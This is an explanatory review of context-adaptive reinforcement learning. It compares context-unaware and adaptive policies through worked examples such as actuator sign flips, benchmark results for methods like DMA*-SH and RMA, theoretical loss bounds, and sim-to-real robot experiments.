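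The policies a = −k · x ignore c. Each step multiplies x by 1 − k if c = 1 and by 1 + k if c = −1. The average squared position is 1 + k² after one step and at least (1 + k²)ᵗ after t steps. Any k other than 0 raises the expected cost, so the best of these policies is to stand still, which costs 1 per step and 10 over ten steps.

A history-dependent policy can instead start with a small test action, a = −0.1. If x falls to 0.9, then c = 1 and the next action should be −0.9. If x rises to 1.1, then c = −1 and the next action should be +1.1. Either way, x reaches 0 on the second step and stays there.

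| Policy | Cost if c = 1 | Cost if c = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −x | 0 | 1,398,100 | 699,050 |
| a = −0.1x | 3.7 | 33.0 | 18.4 |
| Stand still | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Test, then correct | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Knows c from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that does not know c incurs an average penalty of 1 + a² for its first action, whatever it does afterwards. The minimum is 1, and the test move adds only 0.01.

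This comparison covers only linear context-unaware policies. A nonlinear memoryless policy could match the testing policy exactly by choosing −0.1 at x = 1, −0.9 at x = 0.9 and +1.1 at x = 1.1. This works because the agent always starts from the same place, so its position reveals c. If episodes could also start at 0.9 or 1.1, position would no longer reveal c and the policy would fail. Benjamins and colleagues acknowledge that observations sometimes encode the context in this way, but do not consider it a reliable way to avoid conflicts.

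Benad and colleagues prove a more general version of the argument. Reversing the actuator has the same effect as leaving it alone and reversing every action. Let J₊(π) be a policy's return with the normal actuator, and let −π be the policy's mirror image, which reverses every action. If J₊(π) + J₊(−π) ≤ 2Δ for every memoryless policy, then no memoryless policy can have an average return above Δ over the two actuator signs. The condition is an assumption that a policy and its mirror image cannot both make progress on the task. The linear policies above satisfy it, since each has a combined cost of at least 20 with its mirror image, but the nonlinear policy violates it, with a combined cost of only 2.02.

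Control engineers know this problem as an unknown control direction. A controller that contained the correct sign would stabilise the system, as *Funnel control* (2023) explains, but nobody can build it without knowing the sign. According to *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020), Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every linear system of this kind, and Nussbaum proved the conjecture false. For a system with one variable x, *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) gives the solution as

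u = N(k) · x, where k grows at the rate x².

Here u is the control signal and N is a function that swings between positive and negative values of increasing size as k grows, such as k · sin √k. While x is away from 0, k grows, so the controller pushes in alternating directions, harder each time. Once it pushes hard enough in the right direction, x shrinks towards 0 and k settles. The controller is history-dependent, because k depends on past values of x, but it never explicitly estimates the sign.

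### Overlap as a matter of degree

Adaptation is mostly unnecessary in the example if c instead ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so that the actuator varies in strength but not direction. The policy a = −x then at least halves the distance to 0 at every step. Its cost over ten steps is at most 0.33 in any context, which is lower than the testing policy's cost in the sign-flip problem. Whether contexts overlap therefore depends on the range of contexts as well as the task. Beukman and colleagues saw the same contrast once their simple control problem included both signs.

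Under a literal reading of the formal definition, the contexts between 0.5 and 1.5 would still be non-overlapping, because the first step incurs a loss of at least 0.25 in some context and the loss therefore cannot become arbitrarily small. Most families with varying physics would also count as non-overlapping, for similar reasons. Benad and colleagues call their definition conceptual. They label actual tasks by whether reversed or swapped actions make the right behaviours incompatible, and by how well strong context-unaware agents perform.

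Benjamins and colleagues found that the loss can be large even when only ordinary physical quantities vary. They trained one context-unaware agent on 64 versions of CartPole with different pole lengths, and a separate specialist on each version. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and completed about 40% fewer episodes. The loss was smaller on Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pole up and hold it upright. Some of the CartPole loss probably comes from the difficulty of learning 64 versions at once, since Beukman and colleagues' context-unaware policy caught up on CartPole after longer training.

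Giving the agent the context had mixed effects. When the viscosity around a simulated walker varied, an agent that received the viscosity as an input learned faster and reached a higher final score. On Pendulum with varying pole lengths, the extra input made no meaningful difference on average. The agent with the input did better on some unseen lengths but far worse on others.

### DMA*-SH: one set of generated weights for three networks

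Benad and colleagues designed their method, DMA*-SH, for non-overlapping contexts that the agent has to infer. DMA stands for "dynamics model-aligned" and SH for "shared hypernetwork", while the asterisk marks changes that make the encoder more stable. The method works as follows:

1. An encoder reads recent transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the resulting change in state, and outputs eight numbers, z.
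2. A hypernetwork turns z into the weights ω of a small adapter.
3. Three networks use an adapter with these same weights: a dynamics model that predicts the next change in state, the policy, and the value estimate.
4. The dynamics model's squared prediction error trains the encoder, the hypernetwork and the model itself.
5. SAC trains the policy and the value estimate from the reward, but treats ω as fixed.

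The Decision Adapter, by contrast, uses separate hypernetworks for the policy and the value estimate.

Several features keep the encoder from relying on fine detail. For most of the simulated robots, its window covers the last 128 transitions, but it reads only a random fifth of them, in random order. During training, each state, action and change is also dropped from its input with a probability of 40%. A final step forces the eight outputs into two groups of four positive numbers, with each group adding up to 1.

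The fifth step, which blocks the policy's gradients, was essential. When the researchers let the policy's training signal alter the shared hypernetwork, returns fell to nearly zero on the non-overlapping tasks they tested. Letting the value estimate's training signal alter it also hurt performance. They argue that a wrong guess about the sign makes the policy fail completely, so early rewards provide little information about how to improve the guess. Prediction error is informative from the first transition, because if the model predicts that x will rise and it falls, the guess about the sign was wrong. Using a separate hypernetwork for each of the three networks also worked less well than sharing one.

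There is a theoretical argument for generating weights as well, but it is weaker for a pure sign flip than it first appears. Benad and colleagues prove that concatenation can only approximate the product s · z when both vary continuously, because a standard network's output consists of flat pieces, whereas the product is curved. But if c is exactly +1 or −1 and s lies between −M and M, then

c · s = |s + M · c| − M,

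which a standard network can compute with two hidden units. Concatenation should therefore be able to handle a known sign. Generated weights have a clearer advantage when the context varies continuously, and Benad and colleagues argue that they also cope better with noise in an inferred z.

### The Actuator Inversion Benchmark

Benad and colleagues built the Actuator Inversion Benchmark to test the method. Their main comparison has nine non-overlapping tasks and five overlapping ones. Five of the non-overlapping tasks may reverse the actuators. These include pushing a point mass to a goal, balancing a pole, running, and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Three more may swap two control channels, so that a push along one axis acts along the other. The last is a version of Beukman and colleagues' control problem, in which a coefficient can be positive or negative. The other eight non-overlapping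 tasks also vary a physical quantity such as mass, pole length or arm length. The overlapping tasks vary only continuous quantities, such as gravity together with actuator strength.

The researchers trained each method ten times, with 20 training contexts for each agent. They tested the agents on those contexts, on 20 new ones from the same ranges and on 20 from outside those ranges. The point mass, for example, weighed between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, and less than 0.5 or more than 1.5 in the last and hardest test. Both directions of the actuator appeared in training, however, so the agents never had to handle a new kind of reversal.

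The table gives scores on a scale where 0 and 1 are fixed reference returns for each task. The pooled columns average over all three sets of contexts, including the training set, while the others cover only contexts outside the training ranges. Plain DMA infers the context but concatenates it with the state. AMAGO uses a recurrent network here instead of a transformer. All the other methods use SAC.

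| Method | Overlapping, pooled | Non-overlapping, pooled | Overlapping, outside range | Non-overlapping, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| True context, concatenated | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Decision Adapter with true context | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| AMAGO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| DMA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| DMA*-SH | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

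Adaptation gains little when contexts overlap. Concatenating the true context does not improve the pooled score, and the best method in the table scores only 0.05 higher than domain randomisation. When contexts do not overlap, every adaptive method gains at least 0.31, and DMA*-SH nearly doubles the score. The point mass task shows both cases. Outside the training range, domain randomisation scored 61 out of 100 and DMA*-SH scored 69 when mass and friction varied. When mass and the actuator's direction varied, they scored 16 and 71.

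A context-unaware policy cannot solve the non-overlapping tasks even in familiar contexts. Domain randomisation, which trains such a policy, scores only 0.44 in its training contexts. Its score falls by 0.07 outside the training range, so poor generalisation does not explain its failure. DMA*-SH drops more, from 0.84 to 0.73, but scores far higher both inside and outside that range.

In the overlapping tasks, by contrast, both methods score lower outside the training range, with DMA*-SH falling from 0.84 to 0.59 and domain randomisation from 0.79 to 0.55. Adapting to the context does not prevent the drop. Part of it may be unavoidable, because the reference returns stay the same even when stronger gravity or weaker actuators make a task harder.

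There is also an exception to the averages in one of the two walking tasks, even though its contexts count as overlapping. On new contexts inside the training range, AMAGO, an agent with memory, scored about 4,600, compared with about 3,750 for DMA*-SH and 3,200 for domain randomisation. Memory may not be the reason, because AMAGO also has many more parameters than the other agents and uses a different learning algorithm. In the other walking task, domain randomisation did about as well as any method.

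AMAGO scored 0.73 on the non-overlapping tasks, which shows that an agent can learn to detect a reversed actuator without context labels or a separate dynamics loss. VariBAD did comparably well on the point mass with friction but struggled with the reversed actuator. Benad and colleagues attribute this to its training, which pulls the learned task variable towards a single central value, although the two actuator signs need well-separated values. VariBAD also uses a different learning algorithm, PPO, so this explanation remains untested.

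The same researchers developed the method and the benchmark, which they designed to isolate cases in which context-unaware policies fail. They classed tasks as non-overlapping partly because such policies failed on them, so domain randomisation's low score on those tasks is partly a result of how the tasks were chosen. The comparison among adaptive methods is more informative, but DMA*-SH leads the Decision Adapter by only 0.03 in the pooled scores and 0.04 outside the training range. Some of that lead could reflect tuning. The researchers left SAC's standard settings unchanged, but they chose others, such as the masking rate, by comparing results on six of the tasks, including results in the test contexts. Even so, DMA*-SH had to infer the context and still matched or beat agents that received it.

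### An encoder that knows less and works better

The encoder that carries the most information about the context does not always lead to the highest returns. Benad and colleagues estimated this information for several encoders and found that the one in DMA*-SH carried less than the one in plain DMA, yet the DMA*-SH agent earned higher returns.

The total hides which part of the context the encoder represents. When the context consists of a sign and a mass, the information in z splits into two parts:

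information about the context = information about the sign + further information about the mass.

A sign that is equally likely to be + or − contains one bit of information. Suppose encoder A captures all of that bit and nothing about the mass, while encoder B captures 0.7 bits about the sign and 1.5 about the mass. B captures more in total, 2.2 bits to A's 1, but a policy that uses B will sometimes get the sign wrong and push the wrong way.

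In the point-mass task, the encoder in DMA*-SH came closer to A than the other encoders did. The cosine similarity between the average z of different contexts was close to 1 when the contexts had the same sign but different masses, and between 0.14 and 0.23 when they had opposite signs. The encoder had therefore dropped most of the information about mass but kept the two signs apart. Returns reached their maximum at about the time the information about the sign levelled off, and what the encoder later learned about mass did not improve them.

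In the harder arm-reaching task, the encoder also learned the sign early, but it then kept learning about the arm's length, a continuous quantity, and returns rose as it did. Arm length affects where the hand ends up and how much torque each movement needs, so a policy that did not use it would miss a small target.

Benad and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why dropping information can help. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the variance of the policy's gradient is at most

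V₀ + L² · (total variance of z),

where V₀ and L are constants that depend on the problem. The variance of z comes from noise within each context, differences between masses and the distance between the two signs. Removing the differences between masses lowers the bound, which should make learning steadier. But the bound would be lowest for an encoder whose output never changed, and that encoder would be useless. Something else has to preserve the sign, and here that is the prediction loss, since a model that has the sign wrong predicts motion in the wrong direction.

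An adaptive policy can therefore be invariant to part of the context. In the point-mass task, it receives nearly the same z for a light mass and a heavy one, so it treats them alike, much as a policy built on invariant features treats red and blue backgrounds alike. However, no term in the loss makes the encoder ignore mass, and encoding mass can improve predictions because mass affects motion. Benad and colleagues attribute the compression to the encoder's eight bounded outputs and masked inputs, which limit its capacity and so favour the information that improves predictions most. In these tasks that was the sign, which also mattered most for control. The same encoder could discard a property that had only a small effect on motion but a large effect on which action was right.

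## How reliably the context must be identified

In the point-mass task, the encoder in DMA*-SH could ignore the mass, but it had to identify the actuator's sign correctly early in the episode. The speed and accuracy an encoder needs depend on how much reward the agent loses while identifying the context and how well it could perform without knowing the context.

### A break-even calculation

The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. An episode lasts T steps and takes place in one of two contexts. A robust action earns 0.6 per step in either context. A specialised action earns 1 per step in the context it suits and 0 in the other. To identify the context, the agent spends k steps that earn nothing, and then chooses the right specialised action with probability q. Adapting has the higher expected return when

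(T − k) · q > 0.6 · T.

| Episode length T | Identification steps k | Accuracy q needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Above 0.67 |
| 20 | 5 | Above 0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | Impossible |

Once identification takes 40% of the episode, it isn't worthwhile even with perfect accuracy. If the robust action earned 0.9 per step, as it might when contexts largely overlap, even perfect identification in the first row would only match the robust action's total reward.

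In the earlier gravity example, a long jump happens 60% of the time under weak gravity and 20% under strong. An agent that makes five test jumps and applies Bayes' rule identifies the gravity correctly about 82.5% of the time. In a 20-step episode, adapting then earns 15 × 0.825 ≈ 12.4, slightly more than the robust action's 12. Ten test jumps raise the accuracy to 91% but leave only ten steps to use the result, so adapting earns 9.1. In a 100-step episode, adapting after ten test jumps earns 82, compared with 60 for the robust action.

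A good adaptive policy can improve on these figures because it doesn't have to commit to one context. If two of the five jumps are long, the probability of weak gravity is only 53%. A specialised action is better only above 60%, so the agent should keep to the robust one. This requires a belief over contexts, like VariBAD's, instead of a single estimate. The robust action may also reveal the context, in which case the agent loses no reward during the k steps and q has to exceed only 0.6.

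### How the loss depends on the difference between contexts

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) derives bounds on what an agent loses by not knowing its context at the start. The simulator contains M candidate environments, one of which matches the real world. Training draws each candidate equally often and selects the history-dependent policy with the highest average return. This is domain randomisation with memory, so the policy can adapt. Its loss is the best possible return in the real environment minus its own return there.

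The bounds depend on whether the candidates are separated. Two candidates are separated by δ if there is some state and action for which their probabilities of the next states differ by at least δ in total. If a jump clears a gap 60% of the time in one candidate and 20% in the other, the total difference is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Up to a constant factor, the loss is at most

- D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ if every pair is separated by δ;
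- D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)) if some pairs may be arbitrarily similar.

Here H is the number of steps in an episode and S is the number of states. The agent needs at most D steps, on average, to get from any state to any other. With separation, the loss hardly depends on episode length. Squaring H raises the bound at most eightfold, while halving δ raises it at least sixteenfold.

The proof compares the trained policy with a simpler policy, without examining what the trained policy does. The simpler policy visits the revealing states, rules out candidates that don't fit, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. If it loses at most C in every candidate, its losses add up to at most M · C. The trained policy has the best average return, so its losses cannot add up to more, and its loss in the real environment is also at most M · C.

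Without separation, the agent may never identify its environment, but confusing similar environments also tends to lose less reward. Suppose a wrong choice loses ε per step, and telling two environments apart takes about 1/ε² steps. The agent then loses about 1/ε before it can tell them apart, or εH if the episode ends first. The loss is largest when ε = 1/√H, where it is √H. Over 10,000 steps, that is 100, or 1% of the largest possible return if the maximum reward per step is 1. Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid a loss of order √(DMH) in the worst case. A memoryless policy can do much worse, because it may lose a fixed amount at every step.

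These results describe how the loss grows, but they are not very informative about episodes of ordinary length. With ten candidates, D = 20 and a constant factor of 1, the second bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only in episodes of more than about seven million steps. The theory also assumes that training finds the best policy and that the agent can recover from any mistake. If a test jump can drop the player into a pit with no way out, D is infinite and the loss can grow in proportion to H.

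Most simulators also vary continuous quantities such as friction, so the number of candidates is infinite. The bound for this case divides by the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out that this probability shrinks exponentially as the number of parameters grows. If a close match requires each of six parameters to fall within a particular tenth of its range, uniform sampling produces one on average once in a million draws. The designer therefore needs good prior knowledge of the real environment to choose the training distribution. Adversarial training avoids this dependence by optimising for the worst candidate.

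### When behaviour hides the context

Separation guarantees only that a revealing state and action exist, and the agent still has to visit that state and take that action. In a grid with a hidden wind, for example, an agent drifts as it crosses open space, but not as it moves along the downwind wall, which blocks the drift.

Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much the context would add to what the current state and action already tell a predictor. They call this quantity predictive headroom:

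headroom = E[ KL( Tᶜ(s′ | s, a) ‖ T̄(s′ | s, a) ) ].

Tᶜ is the distribution over next states in context c. T̄ is the average of these distributions, weighted by each context's probability given the current state and action. Suppose a control works normally or in reverse with equal probability. Knowing which improves the prediction of the agent's next position by log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. This improvement falls to zero if the agent's position already reveals whether the control is reversed, or if walls block movement in both directions.

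The researchers recorded 5,000 episodes of random actions in each of three environments. In Wind, a hidden wind could push the agent after each move on a small grid. In Resistance, actions on the same grid failed with a hidden probability. In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulled on a moving point. The first column of figures compares the contexts over a fixed set of states and actions, and the second compares them over those the agent visited. The third is the headroom, which also accounts for what can be inferred about the context from the visited states.

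| Environment | Fixed states | Visited states | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Headroom is low in all three environments, but for different reasons. In Resistance, the contexts differ little anywhere. In Wind they differ a lot, but the agent always starts in the same corner, so its later position shows which way the wind has carried it. A memoryless policy could use this evidence, much as one could infer the actuator's sign from its position when every episode started at x = 1. Unequal episode lengths could also explain part of the fall in Wind's headroom, because winds that quickly carry the agent to the goal contribute fewer steps. However, Attractor's episodes all had the same length, and its headroom fell by a similar proportion.

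Experiments with resets confirmed that the state contains evidence about the context. When Smirnov and colleagues gave the agent in Wind a random cell and direction every ten steps, without changing the wind, headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411. Resetting every two steps raised it to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting position and velocity every ten steps raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.473, but resetting position alone raised it only to 0.143, because the velocity still indicated the direction of the pull.

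A context encoder that brings no gain in an environment like Wind may therefore work well but have nothing to add. A wider range of winds would not necessarily make the test harder. The measurements cover only random actions and one-step predictions, and the researchers trained no policies. A trained agent visits different states, and a small difference in predictions can still determine which action is right.

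Recorded data can make the context even harder to identify. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) adapted VariBAD to learn from the training logs of ordinary agents, each trained on a single task. In one domain, the goal was somewhere on a semicircle, and each agent had learned to go straight to its own goal. One log shows a reward on the left and another on the right. A single environment with rewards on both sides would explain both logs, so an encoder can fit the data without learning that there are two tasks. After training on such data, the encoder's belief placed the goal wherever the agent first reached the semicircle.

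Data is ambiguous if one environment, explored by two different policies, could have produced the logs of two different tasks. More data of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity. It is enough for the logs of every pair of tasks to share at least one state and action where the two tasks differ. This is stricter than the separation condition, which requires only that such a state and action exist.

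One way to meet the condition is to run every agent's policy in every training environment. If the tasks differ only in their rewards and the reward functions are known, relabelling existing logs with other tasks' rewards has the same effect. Dorfman and colleagues tested these remedies in seven domains. In the four where agents saw only their own goal or exit, performance was poor without a remedy and much better with one. In the other three, where the differences between tasks showed up almost everywhere, the remedy had little effect.

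More varied logs also helped. When a simulated ant had to search for a goal on the semicircle, the method scored 171.8 with logs that started from many places and 99.2 with logs that all started from one. A stronger algorithm for learning from recorded data raised the lower score only to 112.4. An agent that collects its own data can avoid ambiguity by visiting the states that distinguish the contexts, provided its training leads it to them.

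### Training the estimator on the data it will meet

UP-OSI retrains the estimator for its universal policy over several rounds, because the estimator's errors change how the agent moves. Each round adds new recordings to those made with earlier versions of the estimator, whose mistakes the current version may no longer make.

Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, randomly delete a fixed share of the stored trajectories after each round. If 80% survive each deletion, only 41% of the first round's trajectories remain after four deletions, so newer data gradually take over while some of the older variety remains. The researchers trained estimators on 300 contexts over six rounds, with 20,000 new samples in each. They measured the robustness gap,

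max over c of [ (J*(c) − J(c)) / |J*(c)| ],

where J*(c) is the return of the universal policy with the true context and J(c) is its return with the estimate. A gap of 0.24 means that the estimate costs 24% of the return in the worst test context. The table gives averages over six simulated tasks, including Pendulum and Ant. LSTM and GRU are two kinds of recurrent network.

| Estimator | Parameters | Gap without deletion | Gap with deletion |
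|---|---|---|---|
| Wide feedforward network | 47,426 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Narrow feedforward network | 8,322 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | 7,362 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GRU | 5,538 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Deletion helped the three small networks and made the large one worse. The comparison is somewhat biased towards deletion, because the last column shows the best of three deletion rates, while the column before it shows only one setting.

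It is also unclear that removing old data explains the gains. On Pendulum and LunarLander, the researchers compared random deletion with deleting the oldest trajectories and with sampling from all the data regardless of age. For the narrow feedforward network, random deletion did worst, with a gap of 0.94, against 0.75 for deleting the oldest data and 0.67 for sampling from all of it. For the LSTM, random deletion did best, with a gap of 0.66 against 0.74 for both alternatives. Deleting the oldest data should have done consistently well if stale data were the whole problem.

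Budhraja and colleagues also prove that deleting one random training example can lower the expected test error when the training and test data differ. The theorem covers smooth, strongly convex problems, which excludes neural networks, and it does not distinguish old data from new. It also applies only where slightly stronger regularisation would reduce the test error, so deletion may help there simply because the model fits its training data less closely.

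Even the tuned estimators were far from perfect on some tasks. Every network had a gap of only 0.03 or 0.04 on HalfCheetah with unknown friction, but at least 1.11 on Pendulum with unknown gravity and length. Returns on Pendulum are negative, so the policy's return was more than twice as negative with estimates as with the true values.

### Letting the policy shape the encoder

These estimators learn to recover physical parameters whether or not the policy needs them. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a zero-shot agent needs only the information relevant to its own behaviour, because its policy will not change at test time. Their encoder reduces 20 past transitions to two numbers, averaging over the transitions. SAC trains the encoder and the policy together, so the reward determines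 what the encoder keeps. The usual alternative is to train the encoder to predict the next state, then freeze it before training the policy.

The researchers compared the two designs on four tasks, with ten training runs each. The scores below are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an agent trained only on the task's default context gets 1. They are averages over the middle half of the results, for new contexts inside and outside the training range.

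| Task and context | Joint training, inside | Prediction, inside | Joint training, outside | Prediction, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, time between steps | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum, length | 1.01 | 0.47 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| MountainCar, engine power | 0.32 | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
| Ant, torso mass | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

Joint training outperformed prediction in three tasks but did clearly worse in MountainCar, the only task where the context could reverse the controls, since engine power ranged from negative to positive. This only partly fits Benad and colleagues' finding that the policy's training signal can ruin the inferred context when actuators may be reversed, because joint training got more reward than prediction in MountainCar's training contexts and fell behind only in new ones.

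The encoder's accuracy poorly predicted the return. Ndir and colleagues tested how well a separate model could recover the true context from the two numbers each encoder produced. The jointly trained encoder allowed more accurate recovery in MountainCar but led to lower returns in new contexts, while in Pendulum it allowed slightly less accurate recovery but led to much higher returns in new contexts.

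These encoders also received different data in training and at test time. During training, they received transitions drawn from every stored episode with the same context, including episodes played by much earlier policies. At test time, they had only the current episode, so they had no transitions at the first step. Each agent also trained on only five or six context values. With so few, a network can learn to recognise each value separately without learning much that applies to a new one, as the recurrent policy did in the mazes with hidden walls.

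### When the true context does not help

Perfect identification does not guarantee a better policy either. In the Ant experiment, agents given the true torso mass did substantially worse than agents with either kind of encoder, and during training they did worse than agents given no context.

The evidence from CARL, a library of standard tasks with adjustable contexts, is also mixed. The first paper on the library, *CARL* (2021), reported that access to the context can make training easier and improve generalisation. In the later study, Benjamins and colleagues varied both the pole's length and gravity in CartPole, and the agent without the context did much better than the agent with it. They suspect that the two effects cancel out, so the agent doesn't need to know either value. A policy that receives both values has to learn that many different pairs require the same actions.

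Providing additional parameters can also affect how well an agent generalises. When the viscosity around the simulated walker varied, some agents received only the viscosity, while others received every physical parameter in the simulator, nearly all of them constant. Only the agents given viscosity alone kept most of their performance in new contexts. But across the other tasks, Benjamins and colleagues found no clear pattern in how many parameters to provide. In CartPole, neither kind of agent performed reliably on new combinations of familiar values.

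These results show that a policy can fail even when it is given the correct context, and that improving the encoder would not fix such a failure. They do not show that knowing the context is useless, because these agents all received it in the same way, as extra inputs alongside the state.

### Contexts that change within an episode

The discussion so far assumes that the context stays fixed for the whole episode, which gives the agent time to make up for the effort of identifying it. Biedenkapp describes two ways this assumption fails. Factors imposed by the environment tend to stay constant and then change suddenly, as friction does when a robot steps from a pavement onto grass. Factors driven by the agent's own behaviour, such as its battery charge, change gradually.

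For sudden jumps, the break-even calculation still applies if T is the time between changes instead of the length of the episode. An agent that needs ten steps without reward to identify a surface gains nothing if the surface changes every 20 steps, however long the episode lasts. The length of the encoder's memory also matters, because 20 steps after a change, a window of 128 transitions still contains 108 from the old surface. A shorter window, like the few steps UP-OSI uses, reacts sooner but contains less evidence.

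In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) varied the context within each training episode, for example along a sine wave or in sudden jumps, but kept it fixed during testing. They compared this with ordinary training, where the context changes only between episodes, on CartPole with varying pole lengths and on a walking robot and a racing car with a payload that could shift. Some agents received the true current context and others received only the state. The table gives average scores over contexts inside and outside the training range, again using the middle half of the results.

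| Training | Context given | CartPole | Walker | Racing car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed within episodes | Yes | 429.0 | 31.0 | −85.9 |
| Fixed within episodes | No | 410.0 | 91.9 | 103.6 |
| Best changing schedule | Yes | 468.2 | 151.4 | −35.2 |
| Best changing schedule | No | 462.9 | 131.1 | 592.3 |

With fixed contexts, giving the walker the true context value reduced its score from 91.9 to 31.0. Mráz and Biedenkapp think these agents probably overfitted to the three payload positions in their training set. With changing contexts, the same input was associated with a higher score. These contexts followed a sine wave, which passes through many values between the original three and so makes it harder for the network to treat them as separate labels.

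In the racing game, agents that received the context failed under both kinds of training. They had first learned to drive and then got worse, so the problem was probably unstable learning rather than a lack of information.

The gains from changing contexts are probably overstated, because the last two rows show the best of many schedules, while ordinary training had no comparable search. The racing results also come from only five runs. Changing contexts did not lead agents to more varied states. On CartPole, every type of training covered between 6.5% and 6.8% of the possible states, with no significant differences. The agents had no context encoder, so the experiment does not show whether an adaptive policy could track a context that changes at test time.

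### Changes that only look like a new context

An agent can also respond to a difference that doesn't matter, as policies did when Beukman and colleagues gave them irrelevant context inputs. An agent might use a world model's prediction errors to detect a new context, but the world model can also respond to irrelevant differences.

Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two agents with world models, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room of a grid and measured how well the models predicted the next step in three other rooms. The rules for moving were the same everywhere. In one version the agent observed its coordinates and heading, in another its heading and its distance to the nearest obstacle on each side, and in a third all of these. The measure was

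G = log₁₀(error in the new room / average error in the training room),

so a value of 1 means ten times the error.

Models that used only coordinates made larger errors in the new rooms, especially where the coordinates lay furthest outside the training range. The error stayed much more stable for models that used distances, and models that used both fell in between. Because the new rooms also had different layouts, the researchers isolated the effect of coordinates by keeping the original layout and shifting its coordinates by 26 or 39 cells. The models that used coordinates still made larger errors, even though nothing relevant to movement had changed.

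Mesbah and Wu suggest that an agent could use prediction error to help detect when its context has changed. In this test, that would have raised a false alarm, because the agent's model would have failed in a room where every action worked as before. An agent that responded by testing its controls would spend time identifying the context and learn nothing useful.

Training alone did not remove the dependence on coordinates. TD-MPC predicts in a learned feature space, and the researchers trained linear models to read the agent's heading and position within the room from those features. These models did not always work in other rooms, and the largest failures came when the features depended on coordinates and the room had shifted. Distances avoid this problem because they do not change when the whole room moves, but most real observations mix useful and irrelevant information, as the combined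 version did.

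## Robust and adaptive policies on robots and in tool use

The designer of a grid or a simulated CartPole knows every quantity that can vary, but a real robot also differs from its simulator in ways that nobody has modelled. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists flexible links, fading batteries, worn parts and communication delays among the causes. A robust policy (a context-unaware policy trained with domain randomisation) may never have been trained under similar conditions, and an adaptive policy has to estimate a context unlike any its encoder was trained on.

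### Pushing a puck with and without memory

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target, then ran the policy on a real arm with no further training. They randomised 95 parameters over wide ranges. For example, the mass of each link of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value. Most parameters stayed fixed within an episode, but the sensor noise and the delay between actions changed at every step.

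| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as extra input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, no randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation made the largest difference, since the memoryless policy never succeeded on the real arm without it. The evidence that memory helped is weaker. The recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the memoryless policy in 8 of 12. If the two were equally good, the recurrent policy would still lead by at least this much about one time in ten by chance.

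Memory may also have helped for reasons other than inferring the context, since a policy with memory can average out noise and allow for delays without learning anything about mass or friction. When Peng and colleagues left sensor noise out of training, the recurrent policy's success rate on the real arm fell to 25%, and when they fixed the delay between actions it fell to 29%. Fixing the link masses lowered it only to 64%. However, the recurrent policy did cope with one change in the physics, still succeeding 91% of the time with a packet of crisps stuck under the puck.

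### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Instead of estimating physical parameters, as UP-OSI does, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, let the policy's own training decide what to estimate. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, prepares a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, in two phases:

1. An encoder reduces 17 quantities, including friction, payload and motor strength, to eight numbers, z. The policy receives z along with the robot's state and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
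2. An adaptation module reads the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second, and learns to output the same z. As with UP-OSI, the robot acts on the module's own estimates during this phase.

On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second. The module does not have to distinguish between parameters that affect motion in the same way, which is an advantage over estimating the parameters themselves.

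The simulated test used slightly wider parameter ranges than training and changed the parameters about once a second on average. The robust baseline had the same architecture but did not receive z.

| Policy | Success | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Estimates of the physical parameters | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
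| True z | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

RMA closed 80% of the gap in success rate between the robust policy and the policy given the true z. But the policy that used estimates of all 17 parameters succeeded less often than the robust policy, so adaptation helped only when the estimator had an easier target to predict.

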